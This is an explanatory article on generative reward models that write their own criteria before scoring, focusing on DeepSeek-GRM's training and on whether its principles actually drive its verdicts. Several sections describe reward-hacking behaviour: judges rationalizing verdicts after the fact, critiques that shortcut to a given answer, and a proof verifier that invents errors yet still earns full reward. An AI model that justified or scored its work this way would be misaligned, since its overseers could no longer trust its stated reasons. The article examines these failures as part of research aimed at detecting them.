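# Self-Generated Principles and Rubrics in Generative Reward Models

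## Judges that write their own criteria before scoring

A reward model is an AI model that scores or ranks another model's answers, usually to supply a training signal. Some reward models are language models that explain their judgments in writing. Some of these judges read a question and several answers, list criteria for that particular question, discuss the answers, and then give a score. Developers hope that the judge bases its score on the criteria, but it is not obvious that it does, because training often rewards only the score.

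### What a reward model is for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes many answers, and developers score each with the reward model and adjust the policy towards higher scores. The reward model stands in for people, who could never read that many answers, and Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

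Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program can check the answer, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a sum with the known result. Reward models matter for tasks without such a check, such as advice, essays and summaries. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also describes uses outside training, such as picking the best of several candidate answers or filtering training data.

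A scalar reward model outputs only a number. Engineers typically build one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a layer that produces a single value. They train it on preference pairs, each containing two answers to the same question and a label for the better one. The usual loss is −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), where R is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score increases relative to the rejected answer's.

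A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, and a program extracts the score or choice from it. A hybrid, the semi-scalar model, produces a written critique and a separate number. Writing the text takes time and computing power, but people can read the judgment, and developers can pool several judgments of the same answers because they can vary. A scalar model gives the same answer the same number every time. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's general-purpose language model was tested on RewardBench, a set of labelled answer pairs. It picked the better answer 87.0% of the time in single judgments and 89.6% with a majority vote over six.

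Judges can also be pointwise, scoring each answer separately, or pairwise, picking the better of two. A pairwise judge can't evaluate an answer on its own, which makes it awkward to use with training algorithms that need a score for each answer.

### One judgment from start to finish

In an invented example, someone asks, "My sourdough starter smells of nail-polish remover. Do I have to throw it away?" Answer A is two sentences long. It says no, the starter is underfed, and recommends feeding it twice a day until the smell goes. Answer B is four friendly paragraphs, mostly on the history of sourdough, and ends by recommending throwing the starter out to be safe.

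The judge reads all of this and writes three criteria: a good answer gets the cause of the smell right, tells the person what to do next, and is short enough to read while standing in a kitchen. It then writes a critique that applies these criteria to the answers. Answer A names the cause and gives a feeding schedule. Answer B never explains the smell, and its advice would lead the person to throw out a healthy starter. The judge's verdict is 9 out of 10 for A and 3 for B, whereas a pairwise judge would write only "A".

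In the simplest set-up, the training software reads only the last line of the judge's output. The criteria and critique may or may not have influenced that line.

### From written constitutions to criteria made on the spot

Early systems took their criteria from people. In 2022 DeepMind trained a chatbot, Sparrow, with 23 written rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how human raters tried to make Sparrow break one rule at a time and then reported whether it had. A reward model trained on those reports took a rule as part of its input and predicted whether Sparrow had broken it. The researchers said the list would need substantial expansion before real-world use.

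In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human raters with a language model. They wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, drew one at random for each comparison, and asked the model which of two answers fitted it better. They then trained a reward model on those choices. One of their motives was transparency. A short list lets anybody read the criteria, which nobody could work out by reading tens of thousands of preference labels.

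The same work also provides early evidence that a model's written reasoning can be unreliable. In another stage of the method, a model criticised its own answer according to a principle and then revised it. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful anyway. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That reason seems weak, since the critiques were often wrong and the result hardly depended on them.

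Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that constitutions are vague, since an instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the judge to decide what harm is. They broke their policy into small yes-or-no propositions (the answer contains an apology, the answer is judgmental), had a language model estimate the probability that each was true, and added up the probabilities using fitted weights. These criteria are about as precise as hand-written ones get. But the policy covered four areas of unsafe content, and the researchers knew in advance what a good refusal looked like.

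Nobody can write criteria by hand for every question people ask a chatbot. Whether an answer should be brief, cautious, funny or exhaustive depends on the question, and a criterion like "gets the cause of the smell right" is useless for judging a wedding speech. Experts can be paid to write criteria for individual questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites HealthBench, a medical test for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. A list of criteria for one question, often with weights, is called a rubric, a term from education.

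*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with a two-stage method called self-principled critique tuning (SPCT). Earlier judges received their principles as part of the input, but DeepSeek-GRM writes its own after reading the question and the answers. It then writes critiques that are supposed to rest on those principles. Each run can produce different principles, so pooling several runs brings in several points of view.

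The second attraction of self-written criteria was that a developer who saw a strange score could read the criteria and look for the mistake. But this only works if the criteria influenced the score.

### GRPO and the KL penalty

Developers often train these judges with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model in training writes a group of outputs, and a reward function scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each score and, in the original version, divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes outputs above the average more likely and outputs below it less likely. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead. If every output in the group succeeds, or every one fails, the rewards are equal and only the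 KL term described next still changes the model, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. When the model in training is a judge, each output is a complete judgment, with criteria, critique and verdict. A common choice is a verdict-only reward, which depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. The algorithm then makes the whole text more or less likely, so a correct verdict reinforces poor criteria as much as good ones.

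The KL penalty lowers a model's training objective as the model drifts away from a reference copy, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Training maximises the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where r is the reward for output y to input x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this term, the model may find and exploit the reward model's errors. The term also helps to preserve what the model already knew. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that the penalty limits drift but cannot correct a faulty reward, and adds that some recent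 large-scale training works without it. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-GRM with a larger β than usual, instead of a separate reward for correct formatting, to keep the judgments in the right format and avoid severe biases.

### Three design choices

Judges that use generated criteria differ a great deal, and evidence about one design may not carry over to another.

A judge can write its criteria in the same pass as its verdict or in a separate call. DeepSeek-GRM writes both in one continuous text. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a baseline that calls the same model twice: in the first call, the model sees only the user's prompt and writes four to seven checkable questions, and in the second, it judges two answers against them. Liu and Wang's system ReVeR, described in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), uses one trained model to generate the rubric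 and another to judge. Separating the steps lets an experimenter swap the rubric without changing anything else, and lets a developer train the rubric generator on its own.

Judges also differ in whether they see the answers before writing criteria. Writing the criteria in a separate call does not mean the answers are hidden, since *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a separate rubric-writing prompt that includes them. The argument for showing the answers is that criteria should tell them apart, and a list written without seeing them may consist of things both do well. Liu and Wang, however, argue that criteria drawn from a comparison tend to overlook whatever all the answers get right or all get wrong. Neither sourdough answer mentions checking for mould, so a comparison of the two would probably never produce that criterion. Liu and Wang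 also suspect that a generator trained on comparison-based rubrics may inherit this bias even if it later sees only the question.

The last step is to combine the judgments on each criterion into one verdict. Explicit aggregation does this with a formula. In ReVeR, each hard rule earns 0 or 1 and each softer principle earns 0 to 100. The overall score is the number of hard rules satisfied plus the sum of the principle scores divided by (101 × the number of principles). The second term is always below 1, so high principle scores can't make up for breaking one more hard rule. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the rubric and decides the overall score itself, as in a baseline from *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) where the judge considers all the criteria together and returns one number.

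STEP-GRM, from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, records a winner or a tie under each criterion and then writes a final preference. It does not use a formula to calculate that preference from the per-criterion results.

| System | Where the criteria are written | What the writer has read | How the verdict arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM (Liu and colleagues) | Same pass as the verdict | Question and answers | Judge writes a score for each answer |
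| STEP-GRM (Chen and colleagues) | Same pass as the verdict | Question and both answers | Judge writes a preference after per-criterion verdicts |
| Two-call baseline (*Support Vector Rubrics*) | Separate call, same model | Question only | Judge picks one answer |
| ReVeR (Liu and Wang) | Separate model | Question only | Formula |

### What it would mean for criteria to constrain a verdict

A judge rewarded for picking the right winner can choose by a surface cue, such as length or style, and then produce criteria and findings to match. Chen and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalization and have some evidence for it. When they trained a judge on the outcome alone, the agreement between its final choices and human preferences rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but the accuracy of its verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%.

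So do the criteria constrain the verdict? That could mean at least three things.

It could mean that the score follows from the criteria. One way to test this is to hide the last line of the sourdough judgment and ask a careful reader which answer won. If the reader picks A and the hidden verdict is B, the score does not follow. Using a formula ensures that the findings are added up correctly, but a judge can still adjust its finding on each criterion until the total favours A.

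Using the criteria could mean that the verdict would change if the criteria changed. Suppose an experimenter replaces "short enough to read in a kitchen" and the other two criteria with a demand for the history of bread. A judge that really uses its criteria should now prefer B. A judge that settled on A by other means may write a coherent new critique in which A wins again. It would fail this test even though it always passes the careful reader's test. A new rubric can also change the verdict without the new score following from the rubric.

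Writing criteria before scores is weak evidence that the judge chose the criteria before it favoured an answer. If both answers are in its input, it can already lean towards one when it writes the first criterion. The criterion about brevity looks suspicious because the correct answer happened to be the short one, and the criterion might not have appeared if the long answer had been correct. Generating the rubric without access to the answers removes this doubt, but it doesn't make the judge use the rubric when scoring.

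A judgment can pass all three tests and still be bad. For example, a rubric written from the question alone might require a warm tone, at least 300 words and some historical background. The judge checks each item faithfully, a formula adds up the points, and a different rubric would have produced a different winner. B wins, and a healthy starter is thrown away. Liu and colleagues note more generally in their survey that a rubric that misses an important requirement can produce a misleading reward, however fluent the feedback is.

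A correct verdict doesn't show that the criteria behind it are sound. Liu and Wang trained their rubric generator by rewarding rubrics that led the judge to the human-preferred answer. The judge's accuracy went up, but the rubrics moved further from the ones experts had written.

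## How DeepSeek-GRM is trained to write principles and score by them

DeepSeek published DeepSeek-GRM and its training method, self-principled critique tuning, in April 2025. The main version has 27 billion parameters and starts from Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek wanted a judge that could score one answer, two answers or many in a single format, and that would improve when developers used more computing power on each judgment. The second aim explains much of the design, because running a judge 32 times is pointless if it writes the same thing each time, and having it write new criteria on each run is one way to get variety.

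The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes an earlier use of pooled judgments by the company. V3 gave feedback on open-ended questions during its own alignment training, with voting to make the feedback more robust. SPCT goes further by training a model specifically to judge and having it write criteria before judging.

### The prompt and the formula

The judge's prompt always contains the same four general criteria: instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. Each has a scale describing what earns 9 or 10 points, 6 to 8 points, and so on. The judge must then add other criteria specific to the question, with weights, write an analysis comparing the answers, and give each answer an overall score from 1 to 10.

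"Self-generated" is only partly accurate, since the judge adds its own principles to a fixed list. In the sourdough example, the fixed criterion "level of detail" favours the long, useless Answer B, while the judge's own criterion about brevity favours Answer A. The weights are supposed to settle such conflicts, but no program uses them to calculate the score. The judge combines the criteria implicitly, so it could give brevity a weight of 40% and then score as if the weight were 5%.

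The model card *DeepSeek-GRM-16B*, for a smaller version of the judge, calls the sequence of principle, critique and score a "transparent" pipeline that people can inspect. This description is true only to the extent that the scores depend on the principles.

Liu and colleagues write the process as two sampling steps:

{p₁, …, pₘ} ~ p_θ(x, {y₁, …, yₙ})

C ~ r_θ(x, {y₁, …, yₙ}, {p₁, …, pₘ})

Here x is the question, the y's are the answers, the p's are the principles, and C is the critique, from which a program extracts a score for each answer. The sign ~ means "sampled from". The subscript θ stands for the model's parameters, and it appears in both lines because the same model writes the principles and the critique.

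The answers appear in the first line, so the judge can already favour one when it starts writing the principles. They also appear in the second line, alongside the principles, because the judge has to read the answers to critique them. This means the judge could ignore its principles completely. Both lines would still describe it correctly if r_θ gave the same scores whatever the p's were. Whether the principles affect the scores therefore depends on what the model learns in training.

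### Stage one: learning from filtered judgments

DeepSeek calls the first stage rejective fine-tuning. The developers start with questions whose answers already have quality labels. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, writes three judgments for each question and its answers. The developers discard the bad judgments and train the new judge to imitate the rest.

A judgment is correct if the answer with the best label gets a strictly higher score than every other answer. The order of the other answers doesn't matter. When there is only one answer, its score must match its label. The developers discard every incorrect judgment. They also discard an item if all three judgments of it were correct, because they consider it too easy to teach the model anything.

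This filter checks only the scores, not whether the principles are sensible or the critique is true, so an output whose scores are right by chance still passes.

The filter could let through many verdicts that are correct only by luck. Suppose the sampling model gets a certain kind of comparison right with probability p. Out of three judgments of an item, the filter keeps 3p − 3p³ on average, where the second term accounts for the discarded easy items. If the model guesses at random between two answers, p is 0.5 and the filter keeps about 1.1 judgments out of three. If the model is right 90% of the time, the filter keeps about 0.5, so random guessing yields about twice as much training data as competent judging. Dropping easy items is sensible if the aim is to teach the model something new, but it shifts the data towards questions on which a correct verdict is poor evidence of a sound critique.

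The sampling model gets some items wrong every time, which leaves no correct judgment to imitate. For these, Liu and colleagues optionally use what they call hinted sampling. They add a line to the prompt revealing which answer is best, sample one judgment, and keep it if the scores agree with the hint.

Liu and colleagues noticed that judgments written with a hint sometimes shortcut the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. A judge comparing two solutions to an algebra problem normally has to find the faulty step. If the hint says that the second solution is right, the judge can skip the search and simply write approvingly about that solution. The critique still passes the filter because the scores are correct, and the new judge then learns to imitate a critique written to fit a given answer. They took the shortcuts as a sign that imitation wasn't enough and that the judge also needed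 reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

The data in this stage mixes about 186,000 judgments with about 1.07 million examples of ordinary instruction following.

### Stage two: reinforcement learning on the verdict

In the second stage, the judge writes its own judgments and GRPO updates it with a reward of +1 if the verdict is correct, by the same rule as in stage one, and −1 otherwise. The reward depends only on the verdict, so scoring the better answer 9 against 3 gets the same reward as scoring it 7 against 6.

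The developers sampled four judgments per item. Suppose three pick the right answer and one doesn't. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. GRPO's formula then gives each correct judgment about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. A poor principle in one of the three correct judgments also gets +0.58. Over many items, a principle that tends to lead to wrong verdicts should become less likely to be generated, since judgments containing it will get negative values more often. A principle that doesn't affect the verdict is neither consistently reinforced nor consistently discouraged.

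Training uses a KL penalty, with a coefficient β of 0.08, instead of a formatting reward. Liu and colleagues also tried 0, 0.01 and 0.02. When the coefficient was too small, the judge tended to collapse on parts of the benchmarks, such as the chat questions in RewardBench, and became biased towards other domains.

That finding makes the principles in the finished judge's output harder to interpret. The KL penalty measures drift from a reference copy that already writes principles because it was trained to in stage one. A judge that stopped writing them would incur a larger penalty, even if its verdicts stayed just as accurate. DeepSeek-GRM still lists principles after reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show that they helped it earn reward, since the penalty alone might have preserved them. The penalty also doesn't favour a good principle over a bland one to which the reference copy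 assigns the same probability, and a reward for the verdict alone doesn't correct this.

### Voting and the meta reward model

When using the judge, developers can run it many times and add up each answer's scores. Over k runs, the final score for answer i is S*ᵢ = Sᵢ,₁ + Sᵢ,₂ + … + Sᵢ,ₖ. The software shuffles the answers before each run because language models often favour an answer for its position in the list.

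Suppose the judge scores the sourdough answers three times. In the first run it gives the most weight to the cause of the smell and scores A 9 and B 3. In the second it emphasizes thoroughness and scores A 6 and B 7. In the third it scores A 8 and B 5. A wins by 23 points to 15. Liu and colleagues call this voting, but unlike in an ordinary vote, a run with a six-point gap counts for more than a run with a one-point gap.

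They give two reasons why it should help. First, scores from 1 to 10 are coarse and good answers often tie, whereas a sum over 32 runs can take hundreds of values. Second, they suggest that if each principle is treated as one perspective on what makes a good answer, a larger sample comes closer to the real range of perspectives. The first reason would hold for any judge whose scores vary from run to run, even one that writes no principles. The second holds only if the principles affect the scores.

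Some of the 32 judgments will be bad, and including them dilutes the good ones. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, the meta reward model, to filter them. It reads a judgment and outputs a number estimating whether the judgment is correct. In the best setting, the software adds up only the 16 judgments with the highest estimates.

The meta model's training labels come from the same rule as before, which counts a judgment as correct when its scores put the right answer on top. The labels don't directly rate the principles. The meta model may have learned to spot sloppy critiques, which tend to go with wrong verdicts. It may also have learned to predict which answer is better and keep the judgments that agree. Either would raise the benchmark score, but only the first would involve checking the principles.

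### The benchmark results of April 2025

Liu and colleagues report an overall score that averages accuracy over four sets of labelled comparisons: RewardBench, two parts of the PPE collection, and RMB. One part of PPE is built on human preferences between chatbot answers, and the other contains comparisons in which one answer is verifiably right. RMB covers a broad range of requests, including ones where harmlessness matters.

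| How the 27-billion-parameter judge ran | Overall score |
|---|---|
| One judgment, sampled at random | 67.9 |
| One judgment, greedy | 69.9 |
| 8 judgments added up | 70.6 |
| 32 judgments added up | 71.0 |
| 32 judgments, meta reward model keeps 16 | 72.8 |

In greedy mode the model always writes its most probable next word, so it gives the same judgment each time and there is nothing to pool. Voting therefore needs random sampling, which makes a single judgment two points worse. Pooling 32 votes gains 3.1 points over a single random judgment. But a developer who can run the judge only once would use greedy mode, and compared with that, 32 votes gain 1.1 points for 32 times as much text. The meta model adds another 1.8 points, a larger improvement for the extra computation than the added votes give.

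For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 71.3 overall and Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 70.5. DeepSeek also trained several rival designs from Gemma-2-27B, each on as much of the same data as it could use. A scalar reward model scored 68.6, a pairwise scalar model 69.0, and a language model that writes its judgments but was trained without SPCT 67.8. These overall scores are close, but the differences are larger on individual tests. On answers that can be verified as right or wrong, the scalar reward model scored 66.7 and DeepSeek-GRM, in greedy mode, scored 59.8. On RMB, the scalar reward model scored 57.9 and DeepSeek-GRM 69.0. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-GRM has trouble with verifiable tasks.

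All these figures date from April 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so a score of 72.8 is a poor guide to how good a judge one could build today. The comparisons between versions of the same judge remain more useful, because they concern the method.

### What the ablations can show

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. Liu and colleagues ran several, all in greedy mode.

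| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 |
| Without principle generation | 67.5 |
| With reinforcement learning, but without the filtered judgments of stage one | 68.7 |
| Stage one only | 68.8 |
| Stage one only, without hinted judgments | 68.0 |
| Stage one only, without unhinted judgments | 67.4 |
| Stage one only, without either kind of judgment | 66.1 |
| Stage one only, without general instruction data | 63.3 |

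The ordinary instruction data matters most, so the principles don't account for all of the model's performance. Hinted judgments help a little, but unhinted ones help more, and Liu and colleagues suspect that shortcuts in the hinted judgments explain the difference. Reinforcement learning adds 1.1 points after the full first stage and 2.6 points when that stage leaves out the filtered judgments.

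Removing principle generation lowers performance by 2.4 points, more than skipping reinforcement learning altogether. Liu and colleagues conclude that principles are crucial. Principles clearly improve accuracy, but the reason is less certain because removing them removes several things at once.

Self-written principles may help a judge partly because they are text. A language model does part of its reasoning by writing, since each word it writes becomes input for the next. A judge that writes a paragraph before its critique therefore has more opportunity to work on the problem than one that starts on the critique at once. The paragraph might help even if it contained no criteria and only restated the request. For instance, a judge that first writes "The user wants to know whether to throw the starter away" may be less likely to be swayed by four friendly paragraphs of history. Many self-written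 principles probably work partly in this way. They would improve the verdict without strongly constraining it, and replacing them with other notes of equal quality might leave the verdict unchanged.

The judge without principles presumably still wrote an analysis of the answers, so the comparison is between more reasoning text and less. The extra text is therefore a weaker explanation than it would be if that judge had gone straight to a score, but it is still possible.

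The results table labels the ablation only as lacking principle generation, so it is unclear how DeepSeek ran it. DeepSeek might have trained a second judge from scratch that never wrote principles, or it might have instructed the finished judge to skip them. In the second case, some drop in performance is almost guaranteed, because principles always came first in both stages of the judge's training. The drop would then show that the judge depends on the format it was trained in, and the content of the principles could still be worthless. It is also unclear whether the four general criteria stayed in the prompt.

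Some indirect evidence suggests that habit isn't the whole explanation. DeepSeek also trained a judge on the same base model without the SPCT recipe. That judge normally writes no principles, yet it scored 67.8, almost the same as the ablated version's 67.5. But it also differs in other ways, such as picking a winner instead of scoring each answer, so the match could be a coincidence.

With eight votes, the full judge scored 70.6 and the judge without principles scored 68.0, gains of 0.7 and 0.5 points over their greedy scores. If voting helped mainly because the principles varied, removing them should have removed most of the gain, but most of it remained. This evidence is only suggestive, because the fair baseline for each judge is a single random judgment, and the ablation doesn't report one for the judge without principles. Still, the results fit the simpler explanation that averaging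 many noisy scores helps whatever the source of the noise.

A better control would keep the length of the added text the same and change its content. One version of the judge could summarize the question instead of writing principles, and another could receive principles written for an unrelated question. If accuracy fell as far as it did in the ablation, the content of the principles would explain the gain. The ablation table includes no such control. Liu and colleagues did compare self-written principles with filtered ones and give DeepSeek-GRM's principles to other models, which tests the effect of content more directly. The drop from 69.9 to 67.5 is decent evidence that asking for principles makes a better judge, but weak evidence that the judge scores by them.

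### What became of the method

Other researchers built systems that separate principle generation from the rest of the judgment, as Liu and colleagues had suggested. *OpenRubrics* (2025) uses one small Qwen3 model to write a rubric and another to judge with it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a rubric generator only for long research reports. *P-GenRM* uses a judge that adapts its evaluation to the individual user, on the grounds that a small fixed set of principles oversimplifies what people want.

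In at least one case, DeepSeek moved away from rewarding the verdict alone. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a verifier that judges mathematical proofs using a fixed rubric written by the developers, rather than criteria it generates itself. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score.

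Its first reward was much like DeepSeek-GRM's, but it gave partial credit and restored the formatting check. If mathematicians had given a proof the score s and the verifier predicted s′, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, provided that the format was right. Shao and colleagues saw that the verifier could report a nonexistent error in a bad proof, give the correct low score, and still receive the full reward.

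To fix this, they added a second judge, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied its rating into the reward, so a verifier that gave the right score but invented an error could receive no reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. The 0.96 may be somewhat inflated, because the verifier was trained to raise that rating. Still, the experiment shows that two judges can score equally accurately but differ in the quality of the analyses they write beforehand, at least as rated by the meta-verifier.

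DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model and this meta-verifier have similar names but learn from different labels. The meta reward model learned from whether the final scores picked the right answer, while the meta-verifier learned from mathematicians' grades of the analyses themselves. Such grading is expensive, and it may be easier in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether an alleged error exists, than for a question about sourdough, where nobody can establish in the same way that brevity was the right criterion.

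For general questions, DeepSeek kept using generative judges but changed where the criteria come from. When it trained DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, each general prompt had its own rubric, which a generative reward model used to score the answers. This rubric stays the same for every answer the policy writes, whereas SPCT's principles can change with each new set of answers and with each run.

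For tasks that a program can't easily check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models. DeepSeek instead prepared "rubric-guided" training data and had a generative reward model evaluate the policy's work. The same network serves as both policy and judge, and reinforcement learning improves it at both jobs. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of varied human annotations because the model can apply its own reasoning to judging. It also calls the resulting scores highly robust, but gives no measurement with that claim. It doesn't specify whether the judge writes any of its own criteria, or whether the reward for judging depends on the score alone. V4 may well still use some form of SPCT, but the description is too short to tell.

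This vagueness is common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 alongside DeepSeek-V4 as models whose developers have built rubric-like criteria into training or data, and notes that developers often document this only partly. GLM-5's developers are a little more specific than most. For chat and role-playing data, they name criteria such as expressiveness, creativity and consistency over a long dialogue.

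DeepSeek had found the year before that a policy can be too lenient when it judges its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked their proof-writing model to produce a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They responded by basing 76% of the model's reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment, whose score included the meta-verification rating. The model then earned more reward for admitting an error than for falsely claiming success. V4's joint training may serve a similar purpose.

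*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), an outside test, gives some idea of how well V4 judges proofs. It asked models whether advanced mathematical proofs were valid, then marked them first on the verdict alone and again on whether their reasons and the location of the error also agreed with experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first under the stricter marking, but correctly rejected only 55.8% of the flawed proofs. Across the models, requiring the right reasons lowered the average rejection rate for flawed proofs by 12.3 percentage points, because some correct verdicts came with wrong or incomplete explanations.

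## What a reward for the final verdict alone teaches the criteria

Training that rewards a judge only for correct verdicts can reward good criteria only through their effect on the verdict. Good criteria may lead to correct verdicts more often, and the strength of this indirect reward depends on how much the criteria influence the verdict.

### The incentive

Let c stand for the criteria a judge writes for some question, and let a(c) be the chance that it then reaches the correct verdict. If a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the expected reward after writing c is

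a(c) × 1 + (1 − a(c)) × (−1) = 2a(c) − 1

In the sourdough example, suppose the judge picks the right answer 90% of the time after asking for the cause of the smell, and 60% of the time after asking for a friendly tone. The expected rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, so training makes the judge ask for the cause more often. But suppose the criteria "helpful, accurate and clear" also lead to the right answer 90% of the time. They also earn 0.8, so training favors neither them nor the criterion about the cause, even though they would fit almost any question.

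Now take a judge whose verdict ignores its criteria. Here a(c) is the same whatever the judge writes, and the reward gives no guidance about content. Only the KL penalty does. Holding a(c) fixed, the mix of criteria that maximises reward minus penalty is

p(c) ∝ p_ref(c) · exp(2a(c)/β)

where p_ref(c) is the reference copy's probability of writing c, β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means "is proportional to". When a(c) is constant, the exponential factor is the same for all criteria and cancels out, leaving p = p_ref. In theory the judge goes on writing whatever it wrote before reinforcement learning, good or bland.

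In real training, each update uses a small sample, so some wordings will precede correct verdicts by luck and become more likely. The same network writes both the criteria and the verdict, so a change that improves the verdict can also alter the criteria. If the penalty is weak, the criteria could drift far without affecting the reward.

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about written reasons in general. When the reward checks only the verdict, its average equals the judge's probability of giving the correct verdict. Two equally accurate judges therefore earn the same average reward, even if one explains its verdicts well and the other writes nonsense.

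So far generic criteria have only tied with specific ones, but they can also get a higher reward. Suppose a judge's overall impression is right 85% of the time, and a generic rubric doesn't change it. A specific rubric does change the judgment, making the judge right 95% of the time when the rubric is good and 50% when it is misguided. If 70% of its specific rubrics are good, its accuracy with them is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%. The average reward is then 0.70 with the generic rubric and 0.63 with specific ones, so training pushes this judge towards generic rubrics because it follows its specific ones even when they are bad. With these invented numbers, specific rubrics get the higher reward only if more than about 78% of them are good. The same reward could therefore improve a judge's criteria or make them more generic, depending on how good its specific rubrics are at the start.

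### How GRPO spreads the credit

GRPO can only estimate a(c) from a few complete judgments at a time, and it gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a judgment the same credit. Here is an invented group of four judgments of the sourdough answers, where the correct verdict is A.

| Criteria | Verdict | Reward | Advantage on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, accurate, clear | A | +1 | +0.577 |
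| Helpful, accurate, clear | A | +1 | +0.577 |
| Right cause, next step, short | A | +1 | +0.577 |
| Right cause, next step, short | B | −1 | −1.732 |

The advantages follow from the same calculation as for DeepSeek-GRM. In the three correct judgments, the generic and specific rubrics get the same advantage. In the fourth, the judge wrote good criteria and then misread Answer B as explaining the smell. The mistake was in the critique, but the criteria get the same advantage as the critique, −1.732. Across the group, the advantages add up to −1.155 for the specific rubric and +1.155 for the generic one.

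Such accidents should average out over thousands of groups, leaving the real difference in a(c). If that difference is small, averaging takes a lot of data. A judge that is right 90% of the time also gets all four verdicts right in about two-thirds of groups (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and those groups contribute nothing because every advantage is zero.

### Criteria chosen to suit a favourite

A judge can also write specific criteria that match its verdict perfectly without having used them to decide. If it already favours the short sourdough answer when it starts writing, its criterion about brevity may only reflect that preference.

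A verdict-only reward doesn't discourage the judge from fitting criteria to the response it already favours, since those criteria get the same reward as independent ones if both lead to the same verdict. It may even encourage this if the judge's leanings are usually right, because criteria that go against them improve the reward only if they correct enough wrong verdicts to make up for the right ones they overturn.

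Some developers use the prompt to try to prevent fitting. The prompt for STEP-GRM, from Chen and colleagues, tells the judge to mark a criterion as neutral when both answers do about equally well, and not to make every criterion favour the eventual winner. In *RightDiff* (2026), a teacher model fixes the rubric and then judges the answers on each criterion separately, without hinting at the overall winner. The prompt for its final judgment also forbids writing that the rubric "confirms" or "correctly predicts" the winner, presumably because models tend to write this. These instructions may well help, but a judge can follow all of them and still choose its criteria with a winner in mind.

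Hiding the answers from the rubric writer, as Liu and Wang do in ReVeR, is a surer way to prevent it.

Other developers build the fitting into the training data. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a judge of generated images on rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote after being shown which image people preferred. They then discard any example whose weighted scores don't favour that image, which keeps Gemini's mistakes about the winner out of the data. Because Gemini was given the winner before it wrote each rubric, the rubrics resemble the hinted judgments in which DeepSeek noticed shortcuts.

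### RM-R1

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case because its judges write their own rubrics but are rewarded only for the final verdict. The judges compare pairs of answers, have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and are mostly built on Alibaba's Qwen models. The main prompt, called chain-of-rubrics, asks the judge to sort each question into one of two types. For reasoning questions, such as mathematics and code, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution. For chat questions, including safety questions, it writes a rubric with weights, justifies the rubric, compares the answers by quoting or summarizing them, and names a winner. The judge reads both answers before it writes the rubric, and no formula applies the weights.

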